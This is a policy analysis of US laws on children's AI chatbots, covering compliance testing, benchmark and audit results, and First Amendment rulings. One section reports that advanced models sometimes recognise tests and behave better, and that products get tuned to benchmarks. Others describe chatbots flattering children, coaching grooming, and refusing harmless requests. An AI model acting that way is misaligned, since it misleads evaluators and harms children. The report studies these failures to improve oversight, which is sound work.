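**The risk assessment** must cover four kinds of harm to children: foreseeable physical or financial harm (including encouraging self-harm), severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must summarise its test results and explain its methods, and if it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests. The law does not specify how long test conversations should be. If the company ended each one after ten messages, it would report one failure in 1,000 and might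 see little to fix.

**Mitigation** requires the company to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks the assessment identified. The company might add a separate system that checks each reply, then find that failures at the hundredth message fall from 40 to 5. The law sets no acceptable rate, so the company must judge whether 5 is low enough. The default one-hour limit helps only a little, because a teenager can send a hundred messages in an hour.

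**An outside auditor** would examine the company's records, including how it tested whether the new system worked. If the company had revenue of less than $500 million, it would not need an audit before 2032, and it might have replaced the model many times by then.

Liability depends on who brings the case. A harmed child's family could sue if the company had no adequate crisis procedure or had not taken reasonable measures to prevent such replies. They could recover their actual losses, but for emotional harm they would have to show serious distress. They could not sue under this law merely because the company had skipped the risk assessment, although a public prosecutor could. The company must keep the relevant records, which could be important evidence, for at least three years once it has notified a parent under its crisis procedure or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself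 because of the conversations.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The maximum for a negligent violation affecting 40 children would be $200,000, which is trivial for a large company, but for negligently leaving notifications on for a million children it would be $5 billion. The penalties therefore deter widespread violations much more than rare ones, even when the rare ones are grave. If a child dies, the family's claim is a greater financial threat to the company than the penalty.

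### A list, a standard or a process

Legislators can write a duty as a list of forbidden behaviours, a general standard of reasonable safety, or a process the company must follow. New York's law is mostly a list. California's law combines a list with a process, and for 11 days in August 2026 the bill also contained a general standard.

That standard would have required companies to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of the four harms to a minor. Legislators added it on 17 August and removed it in the bill's last amendments on 28 August. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, lists both dates. The law still uses the word "reasonable", but only to describe measures against the listed behaviours and the risks a company has identified.

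A storytelling chatbot might learn to stop at a cliffhanger whenever a child seems about to leave, without ever asking her to stay, claiming to miss her or flattering her. The list would probably not cover this design, since the closest item concerns discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. A court applying a general standard could find the design unreasonable if many children lost sleep because of it. A required assessment would uncover the problem only if the company thought to test for it.

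| Way of writing the duty | What it does well as models change | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden behaviours | The company can run the same tests on every new model | Get the same effect from a behaviour that is not on the list |
| General standard of reasonable safety | It covers new harms without a new law | Point to rivals whose safeguards are just as weak, and settle before a court rules |
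| Required process | The company has to look again before each major release | Choose easy tests, or split a major update into several small ones |

A general standard adapts best to new products but gives developers the least guidance. American courts already apply one when families sue for negligence or over a defective product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes the families' argument that harm was foreseeable and that companies released chatbots without adequate safety evaluations. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* treats a chatbot as a product whose maker is responsible for the harm it does, as with a charger that starts a fire. But a lawsuit can take years, and a ruling on a model from 2026 may be of little use in judging one released in 2029.

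A process can keep pace with new releases, but it needs criteria to judge them by. California's list provides criteria for 14 behaviours, so the list and the process are stronger together than either is alone. For anything else, such as the cliffhangers, the company largely decides what to look for and how much risk to accept. The deleted standard would have let a prosecutor challenge those decisions directly, so removing it weakened the law considerably.

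Unlike New York's attorney general, California's cannot issue regulations under this law to fill such gaps. An earlier version of the bill included that power, but legislators removed it too.

### Whether audits would certify paperwork

An audit can confirm that a company wrote a policy and followed it, even if the policy was poor. The last amendments made this more likely. Auditors would previously have reported whether a company had "substantially complied" with the law, but now they report whether it has "established and adhered to policies and practices" for complying.

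The auditor must still describe the measures the company took against each risk, the tests of whether they worked, and any material departures from the law, so checking that documents exist is not enough. This should expose a company that never tested its safeguards, or one that recorded a serious risk and did nothing. For instance, a competent auditor would have questioned the high remaining risk that Snap recorded for My AI.

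An auditor is less likely to catch a company that ran weak tests and passed them. Adam's Law gives auditors access to documents but does not require them to test the chatbot themselves. In the invented example, an auditor who read only the results for ten-message conversations might see nothing wrong. Another new law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, according to CIO Dive, but Adam's Law does not require companies to use these organisations.

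Companies also choose and pay their auditors. A separate law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars them from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Because AB 1405 passed, a shorter version of the audit rules in Adam's Law should apply, which does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The register need not open until 1 January 2029, the deadline for the first audits, so companies may be able to finish those audits before the new rules on auditors apply.

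Outsiders will see little of the audit results. The company sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill would have sent every full report to the attorney general and given qualified researchers access to audit data. Without either provision, outsiders will have difficulty telling a rigorous audit from a superficial one.

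### Who supported the law, and why

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Adam Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". Groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it in July because they considered its protections essential. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego wanted it strengthened and said that a nearly identical bill, AB 2023, did not go far enough, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*.

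Industry groups were the main opponents. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. Legislators later met some of these objections by repealing SB 243's duties towards known minors and postponing audits for smaller companies.

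In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) supported the final bill and praised it for combining protections with continued access to AI for teenagers. Ten days earlier, the company had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls, break reminders and rules against romance and emotional dependence. The law requires much that OpenAI was already doing, and it costs the company far less than a ban like AB 1064 might have. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to support the law, but that does not make the protections worse.

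OpenAI also helped to shape the text, and its spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". The letter is dated 28 August, the same day as the last amendments, which also removed an explicit right to punitive damages and narrowed the grounds on which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to the governor that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. Nothing public shows which company asked for which change, but the industry got much more of what it wanted from the last amendments than did the advocates who had asked for a stronger law.

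## How could a regulator test whether a model obeys?

California's auditors will mostly read a company's documents. A regulator that wants its own evidence first has to turn the law into scoring instructions clear enough that two people working separately would give the same reply the same score. It then has to talk to the chatbot thousands of times, as children of different ages would.

### Turning "flattery or sycophancy" into a test

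New York's law forbids chatbots from flattering minors or engaging in sycophancy, but it defines neither term. The attorney general could issue regulations that break these terms down into behaviours a tester can recognise. The table shows one way to do this, with invented examples.

| Behaviour | What the child does | Failing reply | Passing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that the work does not earn | Asks for an opinion on a history essay that cites no evidence | "This is brilliant. Don't change a word." | "Your opening is clear. The second paragraph needs a source." |
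| Giving up a correct answer | Insists, with no new argument, that x is 5.5 | "You're right, sorry!" | "I see how you got that. Put 5.5 back into the equation and see what happens." |
| Taking the child's side without grounds | Calls her friend a traitor for missing a birthday party | "She never deserved you." | "That sounds disappointing. Do you know why she didn't come?" |

All three passing replies are friendly, because a reply should not lose marks for ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026) is a benchmark designed to measure sycophancy in multi-turn conversations without penalising empathy.

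The tester usually instructs a second language model to play a pupil of a certain age. Testing the three behaviours with simulated pupils aged 8, 11, 14 and 17, in conversations of 5, 50 and 200 messages, gives 36 combinations.

A chatbot can look safer than it is when a weak model simulates the child. *FIGS* compared three models in the role of the user. The choice barely affected sycophancy rates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in 38% to 42% of conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% to 72%, whichever model played the user. But on the benchmark's other set of scenarios, failure rates rose steeply when a stronger model played the user. A regulator should therefore try several simulators before trusting a cheap one.

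The regulator should also ask people whether the test scenarios are realistic. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, had four parents check scenarios written by a model, because such scenarios are often unconvincing. Checking whole conversations took the parents three to five times as long as checking single exchanges. Teenagers would judge teenage slang better than parents would.

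The tester also has to decide what the chatbot's instructions say about the user's age, which greatly affects the results. *MinorBench* (2025) measured how often models refused unsuitable requests from pupils. When the instructions said only that the model was a chatbot for children, most models still answered many questions about sex and drugs. Scores were much better when the instructions gave the child's age as 12.

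Those models are out of date, but later tests found the same pattern. KORA, a child-safety benchmark that anyone can run, tested 32 models, each both with and without being told the child's age. Stating the age raised scores by an average of 26 percentage points, according to Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated children aged 7 to 11. Hints that the user was a child improved scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%.

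A company can make its chatbot much safer just by telling the model that it may be talking to a child. New York's rules also protect users whose age the company has not checked, so a test there should include conversations in which nobody mentions an age.

### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot flatters the child in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no flattery is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who finds no flattery in *n* conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The cutoff is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

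| Clean conversations, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The regulator needs far more tests for the gravest behaviours, because a thousand flattering replies a day might be tolerable but a thousand that encouraged suicide would not be.

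The formula assumes independent conversations. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the chatbot handles each scenario much the same way every time, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would. The chatbot could still fail in nearly 10% of the scenarios the tester did not think of.

A test that requires a perfect score can fail chatbots that comply with the law. Suppose the law allows flattery in 1% of conversations and a chatbot's true rate is 0.5%. It would pass a test of 300 conversations only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. If the regulator ran 3,000 conversations and allowed up to 20 failures, this chatbot would pass about 92% of the time, while one at the 1% limit would pass less than 4% of the time.

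Running 300 conversations for each of the 36 combinations would produce 10,800, which would take one person 900 hours to read at five minutes each. In practice, a grading model would score them all, and people would read a random sample and every doubtful case. If the grading model caught only 80% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean conversations would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.125%, rather than 0.1%.

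These limits apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. Real conversations may go worse because children come back for months, let the chatbot remember them, write in slang, use voice, and keep asking until the chatbot stops refusing. But testers choose difficult scenarios on purpose, so a chatbot that fails in half of them doesn't necessarily fail in half of all chats with children, most of which are about homework.

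### What benchmarks and audits have found

The 2025 benchmarks tested models that companies have since replaced, so their scores are out of date. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, used separate prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and found serious failures among models that included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *SproutBench* (2025) covered 20 kinds of child-safety problem and tested whether replies supported a child's development as well as avoiding harm.

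On average, the models in KORA's 2026 test failed in nearly half of the scenarios. They scored lowest in the areas where children use them most, with 26% on educational integrity, 27% on attachment and 28% on mental health. Many of these models are now out of date, and newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points more than GPT-4o, but two later releases, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, lost some of that gain. A pass for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next would pass.

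Herlin also looked at which habits went with a high overall score. How often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation in scores between models, while avoiding human-like behaviour accounted for 1%. New York's law banning chatbots from seeming human to minors could still reduce the harm it is aimed at, despite the 1% figure, because the overall score covers 25 risks, many of which have nothing to do with attachment.

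KORA then tested 11 apps as children would use them, with the companies' instructions and filters in place. According to KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 47% of 1,144 conversations received a failing grade. Seven apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without warning the child. Avoiding flattery was the best predictor of a safe app, which supports New York's decision to regulate flattery, even though the law is loosely worded.

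The apps' settings and policies looked better than their conversations did, so an auditor who read only the documents would have judged the apps too favorably.

Results for individual apps are much less certain than the overall figure. KORA held 104 conversations with each app, four for each of 26 risks. An app that handled all four conversations about a risk perfectly could still fail more than half of such conversations.

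Other 2026 benchmarks point to similar weaknesses. *CAREBench* (2026) used 500 prompts in 12 risk categories and found persistent trouble with emotional dependence. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models in scenarios written for Chinese teenagers, and even the top models gave some replies that received negative scores. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported that Google's AI search features failed in all five categories of severe harm that Common Sense Media tests. The testers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15.

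None of these tests followed real children. Saha and colleagues found the same gap in the wider research, where evaluations of safeguards often measure technical performance rather than protection from harm.

### The audit of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed test of a current product is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The group tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all, after OpenAI launched its teenage version on 18 August. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

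ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting, and it turned down every request for sexual or romantic role-play. It did worse at directing teenagers to sources of help. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the mental-health prompts should include a crisis resource.

| Reply to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
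|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any resource (a hotline, a professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, but the teenage version was not necessarily the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The 74% is far below the 95% pass mark that Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets for clear crisis disclosures.

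Whether a model passes depends largely on what counts as help. Telling a girl to speak to her mother did not count as giving her a resource, although the replies recommended a trusted adult more often than before. A law that listed acceptable responses would settle this before the test, while one that required "appropriate support" would leave the company and the regulator to argue about it afterwards.

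The testers also created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so OpenAI's explanation accounts for only some of the missing alerts.

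OpenAI has a better answer to the test of its age prediction. Over seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to discuss middle school and puberty, and said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the system fails. But the test shows that a 13-year-old who lies about their age at sign-up can spend at least a week in the adult version, with what OpenAI describes as some added protections.

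Settings were easier to check than conversations. Parents can schedule Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT shuts down, but a teenager can get around them by changing the device's time zone. Parents can also set Study Hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI says the second workaround is deliberate. A regulator cannot call either workaround a breach until the law specifies whether a parental control must prevent teenagers from bypassing it or only set a default.

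### What OpenAI's rules for teenagers lack as law

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has a section on users under 18. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists the areas that need extra care, such as self-harm, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Some of its rules are precise enough to test, while others are closer to advice.

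| Rule for under-18s | Can a tester score it? | What Common Sense Media found |
|---|---|---|
| No first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic | Yes, usually from one reply | ChatGPT refused sexual role-play but narrated a shooting at a carnival |
| No claims of consciousness or sentience | Yes for direct claims, less easily for hints | It denied having feelings when asked, but gave its favourite colour as "probably deep blue" |
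| "Extra care" not to start talking like a friend | Hardly; "extra care" sets no limit, and the teenager may start it | It told a user with a crush on it that they could "keep chatting in a friendly way" |

OpenAI has also described the standard in two ways. The passages of the Model Spec that Common Sense Media quotes forbid the model to claim consciousness or suggest that it has feelings for a young user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rules out implying that it has any feelings at all. "I'm glad you told me" breaks the second version but perhaps not the first. A company can leave that ambiguity in its own policy, but legislators writing a statute that imposes fines have to choose one version.

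A statute would also have to set a pass mark, name who runs the tests and specify what happens after a failure. OpenAI's document does none of this, and the company can rewrite it at any time. Some of the document's promises concern how OpenAI trains and deploys its models, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that these go beyond directly measurable behaviour. A regulator would need internal records to check them.

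OpenAI now publishes test results for under-18s with its new models, and the areas it lists are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. It does not list flattery or emotional dependence, which are harder to score and closer to what keeps people using a product. In *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, OpenAI asks lawmakers to require under-18 safety policies from every provider. If each company wrote its own policy, the company with the strictest one could have the most breaches because its policy would prohibit more.

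A published specification is still useful to a regulator. A company that advertises a rule its chatbot regularly breaks may be liable under consumer protection law, even where no chatbot-specific law applies.

### Safety that weakens in long chats

In its *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025), Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI usually handled teenagers' mental health well in short exchanges, but that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. Those versions have since been replaced, but the problem remains. In Arif and colleagues' simulations, the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale as conversations went on.

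Many benchmarks score only one reply, so they miss failures that appear late in long conversations. The best remedy is to report failures by conversation length, so that a good result at message 5 cannot hide a bad one at message 200. Testers can save time by loading an existing long conversation and scoring only what the chatbot says next, provided they also run some conversations from the beginning. Almost no tests yet measure dependence that builds over weeks. apgard, which makes a benchmark for young people's mental wellbeing, planned to release a test towards the end of 2026 that follows warning signs over time.

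### Graders who disagree

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, that is only 44% of the way from luck to perfect agreement, a measure called Cohen's kappa. Common Sense Media did not calculate agreement between its graders in the ChatGPT audit. Its less clear-cut judgments, such as whether a reply sounded too much like a friend, are therefore harder to rely on than its counts of hotlines.

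Graders may also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a benchmark for young children's companions, failed chatbots that asked a child for details of the clothes she had described, because this invited her to reveal more about her body. The ChatGPT audit criticised the chatbot for asking too little. After the launch, only 13% of replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, though a clinician would have asked whether the teenager was safe. Both judgments are sensible, so a scoring guide has to define when a question is intrusive rather than helpful.

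Ordinary users are poor judges of flattery because many people like it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Grading models have biases too. *FIGS* used a GLM model to score all its conversations, and one of the chatbots it tested was also a GLM.

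The regulator should have specialists score a few hundred replies independently, then rewrite any rule on which they keep disagreeing. It should accept a grading model only if the model's scores match the specialists' on replies it has not seen. Using grading models from several families also helps. If the specialists still cannot agree about a behaviour, the law is probably too vague to punish it.

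### Refusals that deny a child help

A chatbot that refused to discuss anything would pass most tests for harmful replies. *MinorBench* rewarded refusals, which suits a school tool that should stick to lessons but not an assistant that a frightened child turns to for help.

Too many referrals can also do harm. None of the 30 prompts about ADHD in the ChatGPT audit warranted a crisis resource, but 27 of its replies included one. A teenager who sees a helpline every time she mentions losing her homework may stop noticing it.

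A regulator could set two pass marks for a chatbot, one for harmful replies and one for failures to help. Each dangerous prompt would be paired with a similar but harmless one. For example, one boy asks how many painkillers would kill him, and another asks how many he can safely take for a headache. A chatbot that refused both would fail the second test. The 24 parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed similarly thought a chatbot should explain its refusals and find out what a child means. One of the test questions was whether it was all right to climb onto the roof to see the stars, and a bare "no" would not tell the child why it was dangerous or where else to look.

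### Models that recognise tests

Advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test, and they may behave better when they do. Companies can also tune a product to a published benchmark without meaning to cheat. KORA describes how the makers of one app, Pebble, rewrote their instructions and ran the benchmark again. This is a proper way to use a benchmark to improve a product, but the second score no longer shows how the app would do on questions its makers have not seen. *CAREBench* withholds some prompts for this reason.

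A regulator can keep its prompts secret, change them for every round and use ordinary accounts, so that neither the company nor the model can distinguish testers from other users. Torney explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that Common Sense Media sets up its own accounts partly because tests of the bare model leave out the real product's filters, memory and parental controls. However, a full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed before the results are published. Education Week (2025) reported that Meta made that complaint about the 2025 mental-health tests. Running short automated tests after each update, and a slower human audit once a year, would reduce the problem.

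The strongest check is to compare test results with real use. A company could run the regulator's grading model on a random sample of real conversations inside its own systems and hand over only the totals. If the chatbot flattered children in 1% of test conversations but 6% of real ones, the tests would be understating the problem. Herlin wants companies to share anonymised usage data with researchers for similar reasons. Children's conversations are so private that even grading them in-house would need strict limits on who could read the flagged ones.

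### Open-weight models with no operator

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and alter the model. All 13 models in the Chinese benchmark had published weights. Testing the published version does not show how a copy will behave after someone has retrained it to drop its safeguards.

If a company offers the altered copy to the public, the regulator can test that service like any other and hold its operator responsible, whoever built the original model. Small operators may be hard to find, but testers can start on Reddit and in app stores, where teenagers look for these services. The regulator could also ask the original developer to measure, before release, how much work it takes to remove the safeguards. If a 16-year-old runs an altered model on his own computer, there is no operator to test or fine, so the regulator cannot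 enforce rules about chatbot behaviour.

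## How do US courts treat bans, design rules and limits on chatbot speech?

US courts have so far let California restrict personalised feeds for minors, but they have blocked several of its other child-protection rules for being too vague or for limiting particular messages. The First Amendment stops federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech, and it protects children as well as adults. Most of the relevant rulings concern social media or pornography, so predicting how courts would treat a chatbot law requires some inference.

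### The tests that courts apply

A judge first asks whether a rule restricts expression. A duty to encrypt stored chats, for instance, does not. If a rule does restrict expression, the judge then asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message.

A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The state usually loses if a less restrictive rule would work as well. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Judges readily accept that protecting children is a compelling interest, so the parties mostly argue about tailoring.

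A law can also be challenged as vague if it doesn't make clear enough what it forbids, because cautious companies will then remove lawful speech to be safe. The table applies these ideas to three hypothetical rules for minors.

| Invented rule | Is it content-based? | What the state must overcome |
|---|---|---|
| No notifications after midnight | No; the wording of the notification is irrelevant | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
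| No conversations about politics | Yes; the rule singles out a topic | Strict scrutiny |
| No "unhealthy" conversations | Probably | Strict scrutiny and a vagueness objection |

A company can challenge a law as it applies to its own product or "on its face", meaning as it applies to everyone. The Supreme Court made facial challenges much harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The challenger must now set out the full range of activities the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

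Most of the rulings on California's laws decided requests for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. In these rulings, judges predicted who would probably win, and the final judgment could differ.

### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

California modeled its 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code on the UK's Children's Code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect. A district court blocked the whole law twice. Each time the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted most of the order.

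The Ninth Circuit's first ruling, in 2024, left the code's impact assessments blocked. The code required companies to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material online, which in effect made them judge lawful content on the state's behalf. The second ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, came on 12 March 2026, with Judge Milan Smith (2026) writing for a unanimous panel of three.

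| Part of the code | Position after March 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Blocked | They probably violate the First Amendment |
| Four limits on using children's data | Blocked | Too vague |
| Ban on "dark patterns", a term for manipulative designs | Blocked | Too vague |
| Duty to estimate users' ages or protect everyone as a child | No longer blocked | NetChoice had not shown that the duty violates the First Amendment on its face |
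| The code as a whole | No longer blocked | NetChoice had not shown that the definition of covered services restricts speech in most of its uses |

NetChoice had argued that the whole code was content-based because a company must examine its own content to decide whether children are likely to use its service. Smith pointed out that any one of the code's six indicators is enough to bring a service under it. Some depend only on audience figures, so the code would cover a ride-hailing or payment app that many children used, whatever the app published. Because NetChoice had argued mainly about publishers, it had not shown how the code worked across all the services covered.

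The vagueness ruling matters more for other design codes. The blocked provisions include a ban on using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to her health or well-being, which closely resembles the UK code's standard on detrimental use. In the UK, the ICO can explain such a standard in guidance and discuss it with companies before it penalises anyone. In California, similar wording carried penalties of up to $7,500 per child, and the judges held that it did not make clear what was forbidden. A US state that wants to copy the British code therefore needs much more precise rules.

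Lawyers disagreed about how much of California's code companies must now follow. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* treats many provisions as enforceable. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that NetChoice might renew its challenge in the district court, and that California had agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice did so before. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the provisions that remain blocked as among the law's most consequential.

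### Personalised feeds and like counts

California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, bars platforms from using a minor's personal data to choose what appears in her feed unless a parent consents. NetChoice challenged it too, in a separate case also named *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in September 2025.

The court refused to block the feed rules on their face because NetChoice had not shown how the rules would affect the various services they covered. It also upheld a requirement to make minors' accounts private by default, which satisfied intermediate scrutiny, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. A challenge to the age checks was premature because the state had not yet settled its regulations.

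But the Ninth Circuit blocked a rule that would have let parents hide the number of likes on posts in their children's feeds. It held that the rule was content-based and that the state could instead have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. The district court had reached the opposite view, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Since judges disagreed about whether a rule on like counts was content-based, legislators can't safely assume that a rule is content-neutral because it regulates a feature.

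Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases in November 2025. Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" shape every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that *Moody* protects those choices. TikTok argued that the state could not dictate its feeds, just as it could not choose a newspaper's articles, Courthouse News reported.

In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules for the three companies (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). They had argued that a feed conveys the message "We think you will be interested in this content". Davila called this "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", according to EPIC (2026), which had filed a brief against the companies.

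The newspaper comparison works best when a platform applies its own standards, for instance by removing hate speech or promoting reliable news. It is weaker when software ranks videos by how long a particular 15-year-old will probably watch them. The Supreme Court did not rule on that kind of ranking in *Moody*. But real feeds combine both approaches, which gives the companies a serious argument on appeal.

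Davila also declined to suspend the rules during the appeal, finding that compliance would not irreparably harm the companies (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the rules during the appeal (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

### What the Supreme Court decided about age checks

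In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to see such material, so a state may keep it from them and may check ages to do so. Adults do have that right, but the majority considered the burden on them incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law made adults identify themselves to reach speech they have a constitutional right to see.

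The ruling helps a state that requires age checks for sexual role-play with a chatbot. It helps much less when the chatbot gives opinions or acts as a friend, because minors have a right to receive most non-sexual speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that games were different because players take part in them, but the court gave games the same protection as books. A state might make the same argument about chatbots.

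### How AB 1709 changed from an account ban into a feature ban

The April 2026 version of AB 1709 barred platforms with addictive feeds from letting under-16s create or keep accounts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026). Common Sense Media, a sponsor of the bill, described that version as targeting "the design, not the speech" in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026). In June, EPIC warned senators in its *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) that a ban would probably fail to protect children and that courts would strike it down.

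Legislators then rewrote the bill to forbid the features instead. The Senate passed it 39 to 0, according to Common Sense Media (2026), and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. According to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), the law requires platforms either to offer under-16s an account without the forbidden features, chiefly personalised feeds and autoplay, or to delete their accounts and the personal information attached to them.

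EPIC says the final law preserves young people's access to social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued while the bill was before the legislature that it was so broad it would amount to a full ban for teenagers (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*).

The enacted text supports EPIC's reading. A 14-year-old can still hold an account, search for videos and post her own, and the law does not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds. Under the April version, a platform with an addictive feed could not admit under-16s, but the amendment lets it admit them if it switches the feed off for them, while keeping the feed for adults.

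EFF's reading could still be right in practice for some services. The law doesn't require any company to build a plainer version, and one that refuses must delete its under-16 accounts. Without personalised recommendations, YouTube would still have search and subscriptions, but TikTok would lose most of what distinguishes it. AB 1709 may therefore work as a feature ban on some platforms and an access ban on others. The legislature's findings, however, describe a minimum age, which the companies could cite as evidence of its intent.

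### The November 2026 suits

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate federal suits against AB 1709 on 4 November, asking courts to block it before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. No court had ruled on the law when Lecher reported the suits on 6 November.

Meta argues that the law makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Google says that parents should decide, and that the law would break its systems for helping children find suitable videos, according to Smalley (2026), in *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*. TikTok objects that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. All three also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

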